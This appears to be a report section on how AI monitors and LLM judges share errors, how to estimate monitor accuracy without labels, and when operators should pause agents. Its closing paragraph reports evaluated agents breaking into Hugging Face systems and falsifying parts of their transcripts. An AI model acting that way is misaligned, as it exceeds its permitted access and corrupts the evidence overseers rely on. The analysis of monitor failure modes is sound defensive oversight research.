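Monitors can have correlated errors without sharing any code or training data. Suppose 10% of cases are hard, and each of two monitors misses 55% of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones. Each then misses 10% overall. If their errors are independent within each group, the share of all cases that both miss is 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or about 3.3%. It would be 1% if their errors were independent overall. The correlation between their errors is 0.25, entirely because the same cases are hard for both.

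More capable models don't necessarily prevent shared errors. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that the larger, more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when the models come from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capability increases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) summarises both results.

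As an illustration, suppose a new generation of models cuts each monitor's miss rate from 10% to 5%, but the correlation between their misses rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The share of cases that both miss then falls by only about a sixth, from 3.7% to 3.1%.

### How many independent monitors is a panel worth?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors among nine language models from seven companies. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had also labeled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label.

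The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. To convert this into an effective number of judges, suppose k judges have equally variable errors, with variance σ², and the same correlation ρ between every pair. The variance of their average error is

σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

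The nine judges therefore carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. Five judges with the same mean correlation, ρ, would give 1.95, and no number of judges could raise the figure above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. An operator who treated a unanimous verdict as near-certain would greatly underestimate the chance of error.

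Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators had disagreed, and this measure of difficulty accounted for only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 13.5% with finer groups. The models seem to share difficulties that people don't have. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, which reduced the panel to 1.94 effective judges.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same kinds of task and found that they were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent judges by Kohli's measure. On a task closer to monitoring, labeling 1,000 online comments as toxic or acceptable, a panel of 32 models was worth only 1.68 independent judges.

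None of these tasks involved an agent's misbehaviour, and people disagree about many of the sentence pairs. If the most common human label is debatable, several judges may share an "error" that is a reasonable reading. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity is probably not the main explanation of the shared errors.

### Panels that beat their best member

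A panel can be useful even if its effective number is low. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a team at Amazon had language models check whether a product's description supported a stated attribute, such as the colour silver. Seven models, each with three different prompts, made up a panel of 21 judges. The panel did better than any single judge, although its effective number was only about 2.6 by Kohli's formula.

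| Panel | Judges | Effective number | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kohli, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing an explanation | 9 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the better reply | 9 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Scarinci and colleagues, product attributes | 21 | 2.6 | 95.2% | 92.1% |

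The Amazon result is weaker than it looks, because 88.9% of the reference labels were accepted because the panel agreed with them. An expert's audit of 400 such labels implies that about 2% of all the labels are wrong in the panel's favour. Correcting them would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%. If the best judge had made half of those errors, its score would stay at about 92%, and the panel's lead would be one point rather than three.

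Even where the best judge beats the panel, an operator needs labelled examples to find out which judge that is. On Kohli's first task, the nine judges averaged about 67.5%, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would on average. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for an operator who can't tell which judge to trust.

Choosing panel members that make different mistakes can also help. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with models that overlapped less with the rest. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth for accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. In all eight comparisons, the new panel was more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. However, they chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.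 They compared each new panel only with the original panel, not with the best single judge.

### Internal probes and model families

Two monitors might share fewer errors if they read a model's internal activations instead of its answers, since two models can give the same answer for different internal reasons. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 open models from five families judge claims from five datasets, covering simple facts, popular misconceptions, reading questions and film reviews. They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted.

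The researchers obtained two verdicts on each claim from each model: its output, which was the probability it gave to answering "Yes, this claim is true", and the result of a probe of its activations, trained on labelled claims. The outputs were heavily skewed towards "Yes", so the researchers adjusted the thresholds until outputs and probes accepted the same share of claims. The formula for shared errors then splits false agreement into two parts.

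| | Outputs | Probes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the probes being more accurate. Their errors were about as correlated as those of the outputs (0.28 and 0.25). Another type of probe gave a similar result, with 8.8% false agreement against 14.5% for outputs. Unlike the outputs, the probes were trained on labelled claims, so an operator without such labels might see no improvement.

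Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed false agreement.

| Type of probe | Pair | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Difference between class averages | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Difference between class averages | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic regression | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

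Part of the reason is that two of the five families contained only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, the logistic probes had 8.4% false agreement for both kinds of pair. The one-point gain remained for the other type of probe, but became unclear when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. Knowing who made two models is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how often they are wrong together. Kohli's results suggest the same. Judges from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the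 effective number to 1.93.

A model's maker probably matters more for some lasting faults than for these everyday errors. If one provider updates a model without notice, monitors built on another provider's model won't change, and the two sets of monitors will start to disagree. Apollo Research found that Claude models scored agents' failures leniently and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them severely, which suggests that two monitors from one company can share a bias that a pair from different companies would reveal. The studies of correlated errors didn't test either situation.

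### Shared errors that contradict themselves

Measuring false agreement normally requires labels, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove without labels that some shared errors exist. They used pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims has made a mistake, even if we don't know which claim is false. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, because both have accepted the false one.

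The share of pairs in which both models accept both contradictory claims is therefore a lower bound on their rate of false agreement. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both also accept the true claim. These contradictions show a false agreement rate of at least 6%, while the actual rate is 10%. The other four pairs are missed because at least one model rejects the true claim, so the models don't both contradict themselves.

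When two models judge a pair of claims, one true and one false, the hardest errors to find are those in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. An operator who does not know which claim is true would see the same verdicts if both models were right, so no analysis of unlabelled verdicts can count these errors. The only upper bound it gives is the share of pairs on which both models accept the same claim, which was usually above half and so of little use.

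After the researchers removed the outputs' bias towards "Yes", contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the outputs' shared errors, depending on the dataset. For probes, the range was 5% to 77%. The method works worst on models that have learned to answer paired questions consistently, because they make mistakes without contradicting themselves. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models' outputs both accepted were false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false.

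An operator could try this on monitors by asking each one, separately, whether "the agent deleted at least one file without permission" and whether "the agent deleted no files without permission". If both monitors often accepted both statements, they would have a shared problem. The operator would have to write the pairs carefully, because the guarantee fails if both statements can be true. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims rather than text written by a monitored model, and they suspect errors may be more correlated on such text.

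They then tried to find out which agreed claims were wrong. A classifier trained on both models' activations ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time on the dataset it was trained on, but only 64% of the time on a new one. A classifier trained on just one model's activations did equally well. Ranking claims by how unsure the logistic probes were, which needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes, put the shared error higher 77% of the time. The second model added nothing to these rankings, so an operator looking for shared errors may gain more from one better monitor than from comparing two.

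### Differences that may matter more than the maker

Giving monitors different evidence looks more promising than using different models. Setia and colleagues' transcript judge and record judge ran on the same model, yet only 18 of the 127 harmful runs got past both. About 11 would have got past two independent judges with the same miss rates. The calculated correlation between the two judges' misses is 0.26.

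Scarinci and colleagues, by contrast, found a correlation of 0.53 when one model read the same text with different prompts, and 0.34 between models from different companies. Giving monitors different evidence therefore seems at least as useful as using models from different companies. However, the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, and with only 127 runs, the true correlation in Setia and colleagues' test could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. An operator can also do both by having one company's model read the transcript and another company's model inspect the records.

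Evidence for deterministic checks, meaning fixed rules that give the same answer for the same input, is mostly indirect. In the contradiction test, a simple logical rule exposes errors that a second language model shares. Ghosh's netcat rule also suggests that rules and models make different errors, because it mistook a variable name for the program, which a language model reading the code would be unlikely to do. A rule that checks whether a file still exists will have its own failures, such as looking in the wrong folder, but a persuasive transcript can't affect it. Ye and colleagues' combination of rules, judges and records found far more safety violations than a basic language-model judge did, but their result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rules.

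Using a different type of AI model does not by itself prevent shared errors. Rao and Callison-Burch studied Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. They took 84 of its most confident errors in grading essays, dialogues and other texts, and had three ordinary language models grade the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 96% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. For a similar model from Perplexity, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. No panel that pooled the judges' verdicts was significantly more accurate than its best member. The models may have learned from similar data, or the human graders may have followed conventions missing from the written instructions, in which case every judge would have made the same mistakes.

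*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) separately measures how differently programs are written and whether they fail on the same inputs. The distinction applies to monitors too, because two monitors can look very different and still miss the same misbehaviour. An operator therefore needs to measure whether the monitors fail on the same inputs.

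Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways that parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent those failures, rather than relying on separate designs to differ by chance. For monitors, this could mean reading the cases that both monitors missed and adding a check that uses other evidence.

Such cases have to come from labelled examples of misbehaviour. With 200 examples and miss rates of 10% and 5%, two independent monitors would both miss about one example. If their misses had a correlation of 0.3, they would both miss about five. Two hundred examples are therefore enough for a rough warning but not for a precise estimate, and they need to resemble the misbehaviour the operator wants to catch.

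## What can be learned about monitors when the right answers are unknown?

Most operators have few labelled examples but many unlabelled transcripts, each with a verdict from every monitor. Corrada-Emmanuel traces the study of such data to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 estimated how accurate doctors were without knowing the right answers to their cases. The same approach can estimate monitors' error rates, provided the monitors err independently.

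### Counting observations and unknowns

Suppose a monitor flags 6.4% of transcripts. That single figure depends on three unknowns: the rate of misbehaviour, the monitor's sensitivity and its specificity. It could result from misbehaviour in 5% of transcripts, with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, or from no misbehaviour and a specificity of 93.6%.

With two monitors, each transcript gets one of four combinations of verdicts. The shares of transcripts with each combination add up to 100%, so they give only three independent observations, but there are now five unknowns. With three monitors, there are eight combinations, which give seven independent observations for seven unknowns.

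Hui and Walter found another way in 1980, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) explains it for medical tests. The method applies two tests to two populations that differ in how common the disease is. For monitors, the populations could be two kinds of work, such as bug fixes and database migrations.

| Design | Observations | Unknowns |
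|---|---:|---:|
| One monitor, one kind of work | 1 | 3 |
| Two monitors, one kind of work | 3 | 5 |
| Three monitors, one kind of work | 7 | 7 |
| Two monitors, two kinds of work | 6 | 6 |

R monitors checking S kinds of work give S(2ᴿ − 1) observations for S + 2R unknowns. With a single monitor, there are always two fewer observations than unknowns, however many kinds of work it checks.

Enough observations don't guarantee an answer, because some may repeat others. The engineers' rank condition detects this problem. If misbehaviour is equally common in bug fixes and migrations, the observations from migrations only repeat the three from bug fixes. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very poorly even when the two rates are merely similar. The method also assumes that each monitor is equally accurate on both kinds of work, which may be false if migrations produce longer transcripts.

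### How agreement reveals error rates

The table uses illustrative numbers to show what three monitors would do with 100,000 transcripts if misbehaviour occurred in 5% of them. Each monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and their errors are independent.

| Monitors that flag the transcript | Misbehaviour | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three | 3,645 | 1 | 3,646 |
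| Two | 1,215 | 112 | 1,327 |
| One | 135 | 5,474 | 5,609 |
| None | 5 | 89,413 | 89,418 |

The operator sees only the totals. Each monitor flags 6.4% of transcripts, so if their flags were unrelated, any two would flag the same transcript about 0.4% of the time. They actually do so about 4.1% of the time. If their errors are independent, only real misbehaviour can explain the difference. For monitors i and j,

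P(both flag) − pᵢpⱼ = θ(1 − θ)JᵢJⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of transcripts that monitor i flags, θ is the rate of misbehaviour, and Jᵢ is the monitor's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. The three pairs of monitors give three equations like this one. The three flag rates give three more, and the share of transcripts that all three monitors flag gives a seventh.

A computer can solve them by repeatedly refining a guess. It first treats the majority verdict as the truth, which gives a misbehaviour rate of 4.97%, a sensitivity of 91.1% and a specificity of 98.0%. It then uses those figures to work out how likely misbehaviour is for each combination of verdicts, recalculates the rates and repeats. Without using any labels, the estimates settle at about 5%, 90% and 98%.

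### The mirror image

If someone swapped the headings "Misbehaviour" and "Acceptable" in the table, the totals would stay the same. The table would then show the monitored model misbehaving in 95% of transcripts, and each monitor would have a sensitivity of 2% and a specificity of 10%. Every solution has a mirror image like this, and collecting more transcripts doesn't help to choose between the two. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, note that someone always has to decide which solution is right.

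Statisticians usually exclude the mirror image by assuming that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%, which means that a monitor is more likely to flag misbehaviour than acceptable conduct. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found exceptions. They had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, using three prompts and two sets of questions. In seven of the 42 combinations, the judge accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. All seven involved the harder questions and a prompt that didn't include the reference answer. The statistical method ranked answers worse than chance only in those seven combinations, and it did so in all of them.

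### When the monitors share a mistake

Dependent errors are a more serious problem. Suppose that only 1,000 of the 5,000 transcripts in the "Misbehaviour" column contain misbehaviour. The other 4,000 are harmless sessions that delete temporary files, and each monitor flags 90% of them because it misclassifies the files as the user's work. The totals are the same as before, so the calculation still gives a misbehaviour rate of 5%, when the true rate is 1%. It also implies that 99.97% of the transcripts flagged by all three monitors contain misbehaviour, when only 20% do.

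The calculation has correctly separated the transcripts that these monitors tend to rate as suspicious from the rest, but this division need not match the one between misbehaviour and acceptable conduct.

A fourth monitor would give 15 observations for nine unknowns, and the spare observations can reveal some kinds of dependence. But if the new monitor made the same mistake about temporary files, the data would still fit the wrong answer perfectly. Analysts can instead add terms for dependence to the equations, but as Lewis and Torgerson explain, each term uses up an observation, and three monitors on one kind of work provide no spare observations.

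Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove how little remains if errors may depend on each other in any way. Let P(v) be the share of transcripts that get a particular combination of verdicts, v. Then

P(v) = (1 − θ)P(v | acceptable) + θP(v | misbehaviour)

If the combination is equally common in both groups, the equation holds for every θ from 0 to 1. The verdicts alone can't rule this out, so they are consistent with any rate of misbehaviour. Assuming that misbehaviour attracts at least as many flags as acceptable conduct doesn't help, because the two could still be equal.

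Treating repeated ratings as independent can cause severe errors in practice. Zhang and Martinez collected ten ratings of each answer from each judge and first analysed them this way. The resulting 95% intervals for how often a judge accepted wrong answers excluded the rate calculated from human labels in all 42 combinations. The method also underestimated the sum of the judge's two error rates every time, typically by about 31 percentage points. This happens because the method counts consistent ratings as evidence of accuracy, even when a judge has made the same mistake ten times.

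They then added a term for the correlation between repeated ratings, which requires at least five ratings per answer. The new intervals contained the human figure in 90% of cases on the easier questions and 57% on the harder ones. But the intervals for the easier questions averaged about 53 percentage points wide, so they didn't rule out much.

### A range instead of a single figure

An operator who knows only that a monitor meets certain minimum standards can still limit the possible rate of misbehaviour. If the monitor flags a share w of transcripts, has a sensitivity of at least a and has a specificity of at least b, then

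(w + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ w / a

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. The upper limit holds because misbehaviour alone must produce flags on at least aθ of all transcripts. The lower limit holds because acceptable conduct can't account for more than a share 1 − b of its own transcripts being flagged, so misbehaviour has to explain the rest. Neither limit assumes independent errors.

Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 responses that experts had labelled as toxic or not. GPT-4 called 56.2% of them toxic. If its sensitivity was at least 75.5% and its specificity at least 82.3%, the true share had to be between 46.8% and 74.4%, a range that includes the experts' figure of 65.0%. Adding the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 didn't narrow the range. The researchers took those minimums from the same 1,000 responses, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test it on new data.

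When misbehaviour is rare, the lower limit on its rate is often zero. If the operator of the three monitors knew only that one of them had a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 93%, the operator could conclude from its 6.4% flag rate that the misbehaviour rate was between 0% and 7.5%. That range is wide, but unlike the estimate of 5%, it includes the true rate of 1%.

### An alarm that needs no answers

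Two monitors' flag rates can imply contradictory ranges for the rate of misbehaviour. Suppose an operator requires every monitor to have at least 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and monitor A flags 2% of a set of transcripts while monitor B flags 10% of the same set. If A meets the standard, at most 2.5% of the transcripts contain misbehaviour, but if B meets it, at least 5.3% do. The operator can therefore prove, without reading a transcript, that at least one monitor fails the standard.

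Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, builds an alarm on contradictions of this kind. The paper's example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders read replies from two models, A and B, and decide which is better or declare a tie. The two graders were GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors.

The operator first sets a standard, such as requiring each grader to be right at least 70% of the time for each of the three possible correct answers. The operator then counts how often each grader gave each answer. Grader 2 answered "A" only four times, so it was right about at most four of the comparisons in which A was better. Four is less than 70% of six, so Grader 2 can meet the standard only if A was better in five comparisons or fewer. The same reasoning limits how often each of the other two answers can be correct.

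| Answer | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Most the answer key can contain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A is better | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B is better | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| Tie | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 23 |

If both graders met the standard, the answer key could cover at most 23 comparisons. There are 25, so at least one grader must have failed. Corrada-Emmanuel's procedure reaches such a result by checking all 351 ways of dividing 25 comparisons among three answers.

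Corrada-Emmanuel also states that these counts rule out both graders meeting a standard of 50%, but they don't. If all of grader 2's answers were correct, grader 1 would have scored 75% where A was better, 56% where B was better and 100% on ties. The alarm works only for standards above two thirds. An alarm set at 50% would not have detected that both graders failed that standard when judged against the votes of human experts. Grader 1 recognised one of the four comparisons in which A was better, and grader 2 recognised one of the seven ties.

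The alarm can't show which grader failed, because the same counts are consistent with either one failing. If grader 2 was always right, grader 1 failed the 70% standard on the comparisons in which B was better. If grader 1 was always right, grader 2 recognised only 60% of the comparisons in which A was better and 30% of the ties.

In an earlier example that is closer to monitoring, Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues had three language models check 281 answers to arithmetic problems. Mistral Large called 27 of them incorrect, and GPT-4 Turbo called 234 incorrect. If both models were right on more than half of the correct answers and more than half of the incorrect ones, there would have to be fewer than 54 incorrect answers and also more than 187. This is impossible, so the alarm went off. The true labels show that both models had failed, since Mistral Large caught only 11% of the incorrect answers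 and GPT-4 Turbo recognised only 48% of the correct ones.

The third model, Claude Haiku, called 146 answers incorrect. Its counts didn't contradict Mistral Large's, so an operator using only those two would have had no warning that one of them was missing 89% of the errors. If two monitors agree completely, the alarm won't go off, however strict the standard.

### Reference labels that share the judges' errors

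Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating an answer key as one more grader. If the alarm goes off only when the key is included, the key itself may be wrong. But if the key shares the graders' mistakes, it will agree with them and the alarm won't go off.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, looks for a way to measure this problem. Each judge's score is assumed to be the true quality of an item, plus an error that all the judges share, plus an error of the judge's own. A set of reference scores has the same parts but may contain more or less of the shared error. At least two judges and two reference sets are needed, and they give four observations:

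K = q + c

M₁ = q + b₁

M₂ = q + b₂

P = q + b₁b₂ / c

Here K is the covariance between two judges, which measures how far their scores rise and fall together. M₁ and M₂ are the judges' covariances with each reference set, and P is the covariance between the two sets. The unknowns are the variance of true quality (q), the variance of the shared error (c) and each reference set's covariance with that error (b₁ and b₂). Solving for q gives

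q = (KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

For example, if K = 3, M₁ = 2.2, M₂ = 2.5 and P = 2.1, then q = 2, c = 1, b₁ = 0.2 and b₂ = 0.5. Both reference sets contain some of the judges' error. An operator who trusted the first set would take b₁ to be zero and calculate b₂ as 0.3, making the second set look better than it is. In Sunkavalli's simulations, this effect could make a badly contaminated second set look completely clean.

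The formula works in simulations, but both real panels that Sunkavalli tested failed a check of the model behind it. The model requires every pair of judges to have the same covariance. The covariances differed far more than chance would allow, both among three people who rated 431 stories and among six language models from different providers that graded 499 answers to mathematics and science questions.

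Sunkavalli applied the formula to the six models anyway, using artificial reference sets designed to have correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the shared error. The formula estimated these correlations as 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03. The first set, which was meant to be clean, looked almost entirely contaminated, and the third estimate is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Sunkavalli accepts that the method has not yet been validly used on a real panel.

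If the judges and the reference sets all use a short scale, such as 1 to 5, no number of reference sets is enough to measure the contamination. This is a problem for monitors because many of them, and the people who label their transcripts, use such a scale or answer only yes or no. The formula also counts an error as true quality if it affects the judges and every reference set equally.

### Where outside labels are needed

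An outside label is one whose errors come from a different source than the monitors' errors. A person's careful reading or a server's record of what an agent did may qualify.

| Conclusion | Does it need outside labels? |
|---|---|
| At least one monitor falls below a required standard | No, if their verdicts contradict each other enough |
| A monitor's verdicts on fixed items have changed | No, if the operator kept the old verdicts |
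| Two monitors share some errors | No, if both accept the same contradictory claims |
| Each monitor's error rates | Not if their errors are independent, but the operator needs labels to confirm that |
| A range for the rate of misbehaviour | Yes, to establish minimum sensitivity and specificity |
| Which of two disagreeing monitors is wrong | Yes |
| Whether a unanimous verdict is right | Yes |

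Labelling a few transcripts can expose a bad assumption. In the example with the temporary files, the calculation implied that almost every unanimously flagged transcript contained misbehaviour. A person who read 20 of them at random would find misbehaviour in only about four. That would be enough to reject the calculation, though estimating the true rate of misbehaviour would still require a random audit that included unflagged transcripts.

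Zhang and Martinez found that when judges could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, labelling five to seven answers cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 29 percentage points to 3. They chose the labelled answers so that right and wrong ones appeared in roughly their true proportions, and a random choice would probably help less. The labels did not make the method better at telling which of the remaining answers were correct. If a judge treats right and wrong answers almost alike, its verdict on an answer is weak evidence of whether that answer is correct, and labels on other answers can't make up for that.

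## How should an operator act before the cause is known?

Reading enough transcripts to explain an alarm can take days, and a misbehaving model can do more damage in the meantime. The operator can decide whether to pause the model before finding the cause, based on how likely misbehaviour is and how harmful it would be to pause the model needlessly or to leave it running while it misbehaves. Deciding what to repair requires a diagnosis and can come later. Gaube and colleagues similarly separate real-time oversight, which can halt a system, from the slower work of retraining or redesigning it.

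### The cost threshold

Suppose a needless pause costs 1 and letting misbehaviour continue costs 10. If p is the probability of misbehaviour, pausing costs (1 − p) × 1 on average and carrying on costs p × 10. Pausing is therefore cheaper when

10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11 ≈ 9.1%.

After the single alarm in the Bayes example, the probability of misbehaviour was 21%. The operator should pause even though the alarm is probably false, because the expected loss is 0.79 from pausing and 2.1 from carrying on. The 35% chance of a monitor fault doesn't enter the calculation separately, because it has already lowered the probability of misbehaviour.

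In general, the threshold is the loss from a needless pause divided by the sum of the two losses. The table shows how the decision depends on these losses and on the verdict of a second, independent monitor.

| Needless pause | Continued misbehaviour | Pause above | One alarm (21%) | Second monitor agrees (87%) | Second monitor disagrees (3%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | Pause | Pause | Pause |
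| 1 | 10 | 9% | Pause | Pause | Carry on |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | Carry on | Pause | Carry on |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |

The first row might describe an agent that can move a company's money, and the last row an agent that routes emergency calls and may have padded its reports. After one alarm, the operator should pause the agent if continued misbehaviour would do more than about 3.8 times as much harm as a needless pause. Operators will rarely know these harms precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough.

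### When a further test is worth its delay

In the first and last rows, the second monitor's verdict can't change the decision, so the operator has no reason to wait for it. The verdict matters only if misbehaviour is between about 0.15 and 33 times as harmful as a needless pause.

Within that range, much depends on what the agent does during the test. Suppose the agent has ten hours of work left. Misbehaviour does 1 unit of damage an hour and a needless pause loses 0.1 units an hour, so the totals are again 10 and 1. The second monitor takes two hours to give a result.

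| Course of action | Average cost |
|---|---:|
| Carry on without a test | 2.07 |
| Pause for all ten hours | 0.79 |
| Let the agent work during the test, then follow the verdict | 0.62 |
| Pause during the test, then follow the verdict | 0.37 |

Letting the agent work during the test is better than pausing it for ten hours only if the test result arrives within about three hours. Pausing the agent during the test is even better, because the same 9.1% threshold applies to each hour of waiting.

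These figures assume that damage builds up steadily. But an agent can delete a database in a second, so a test that runs while the agent keeps working may finish too late to prevent the damage.

### Acting on one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall, these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added MCAS, software that moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack is high.

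The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains that a false high reading from a single sensor could activate the original MCAS. If the pilots used an electric switch to correct the stabiliser, MCAS reset when they released the switch and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

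Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure but let the aircraft keep flying. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had met the same problem and landed safely, and the FAA concluded that an average crew could do the same. The second crash showed that this was too optimistic. Three days after it, the FAA grounded the aircraft because flight data and wreckage pointed to a "potential" link between the accidents. The Ethiopian investigation was still open 20 months later, when the FAA cleared a redesigned version to fly. If the FAA had waited for a settled cause before grounding the aircraft, the original design would have kept flying throughout those 20 months.

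The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required a new version of MCAS that compares two sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. A warning light alerts the crew, and mechanics must repair the fault before the next flight.

Boeing based the 5.5-degree limit on the sensors' tolerances and on normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A much smaller limit would disable MCAS on healthy aircraft, and a much larger one would let it act on bad readings.

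Two sensors damaged in the same way at the same moment would still give matching readings. The FAA considers such damage very unlikely, but the redesign also limits the harm if it happens. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser too far for pilots to control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone. An operator can likewise limit the harm from a fault shared by two monitors by capping how much an agent can delete or spend before a person approves more.

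### Switching off or voting

Many people who commented on the redesign, including families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims, wanted a third source of readings so that MCAS could reject one that disagreed with the other two and keep working. The FAA refused because the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS. Its rules require a function to keep working after a single failure only if safe flight depends on it, so MCAS may switch off instead. Voting can also reject the correct reading, as happened on a Lufthansa A321 when two frozen sensors outvoted a working one.

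The useful part of the 737 MAX design is that it falls back on a state that is safe whichever sensor is wrong. On the aircraft, the software disables an automatic intervention and the flight continues. For most AI agents, the safe state is a stop. If an operator instead disabled automatic blocking whenever two AI monitors disagreed, the agent could carry on with the disputed action.

But frequent stops slow down a long task. Suppose each healthy monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable steps, and all errors are independent. Suppose also that an agent's task has 50 steps, all of them acceptable.

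| Rule | Chance of a needless stop in 50 steps | Misbehaving steps that get through |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two monitors, stop unless both approve | 87% | 1.0% |
| Three monitors, stop if a majority objects | 6% | 2.8% |

Voting seems better suited to steps that the operator can undo, such as editing a file under version control. Requiring both monitors to approve makes more sense before an irreversible step, such as sending an email or deleting a backup, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a wrong approval. The same agent can work under both rules, depending on the step. If the monitors' errors are correlated, more misbehaviour will get through under either rule.

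Stopping an agent mid-task can also do harm. An agent that halts halfway through a database migration may leave some records in the old format and some in the new. The operator can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand where the agent may stop, or by having it undo the unfinished step. The operator can also withdraw only the permission in dispute. An agent that can no longer delete anything may still be able to read files and draft a plan for a person to approve.

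### Two opposite errors

After the pause, the operator has to decide what to repair. Li describes the two ways to get this wrong. The team can roll back a healthy product, or it can dismiss the alarm as "just the judge" and release a product that has got worse.

Fewer alarms after a repair are weak evidence that the diagnosis was right, because a repair based on the wrong diagnosis can also reduce them. The swap test is a better check. If a team wrongly blames the monitor and raises its threshold, alarms become rarer while the misbehaviour continues. If the team wrongly blames a new model when the cause is a mismatch between the model and the monitor, rolling back the model stops the alarms, but the monitor will probably fail again on the next model.

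A lasting repair also needs stronger evidence than a pause does. If rolling back a sound model does 5 units of harm and leaving a misbehaving one in service does 10, the operator should roll back only when the probability of misbehavior is above 5/15, or 33%. At 21%, the operator should pause the model but not yet roll it back.

### When the model can alter the evidence

A model with access to its evaluation may be able to change the monitor's settings, the transcript or the labels, so misbehaviour can itself cause a monitor fault. The Bayes example treated the two as unrelated, which is reasonable for a pump because it can't recalibrate its own flow meter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified small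 parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.
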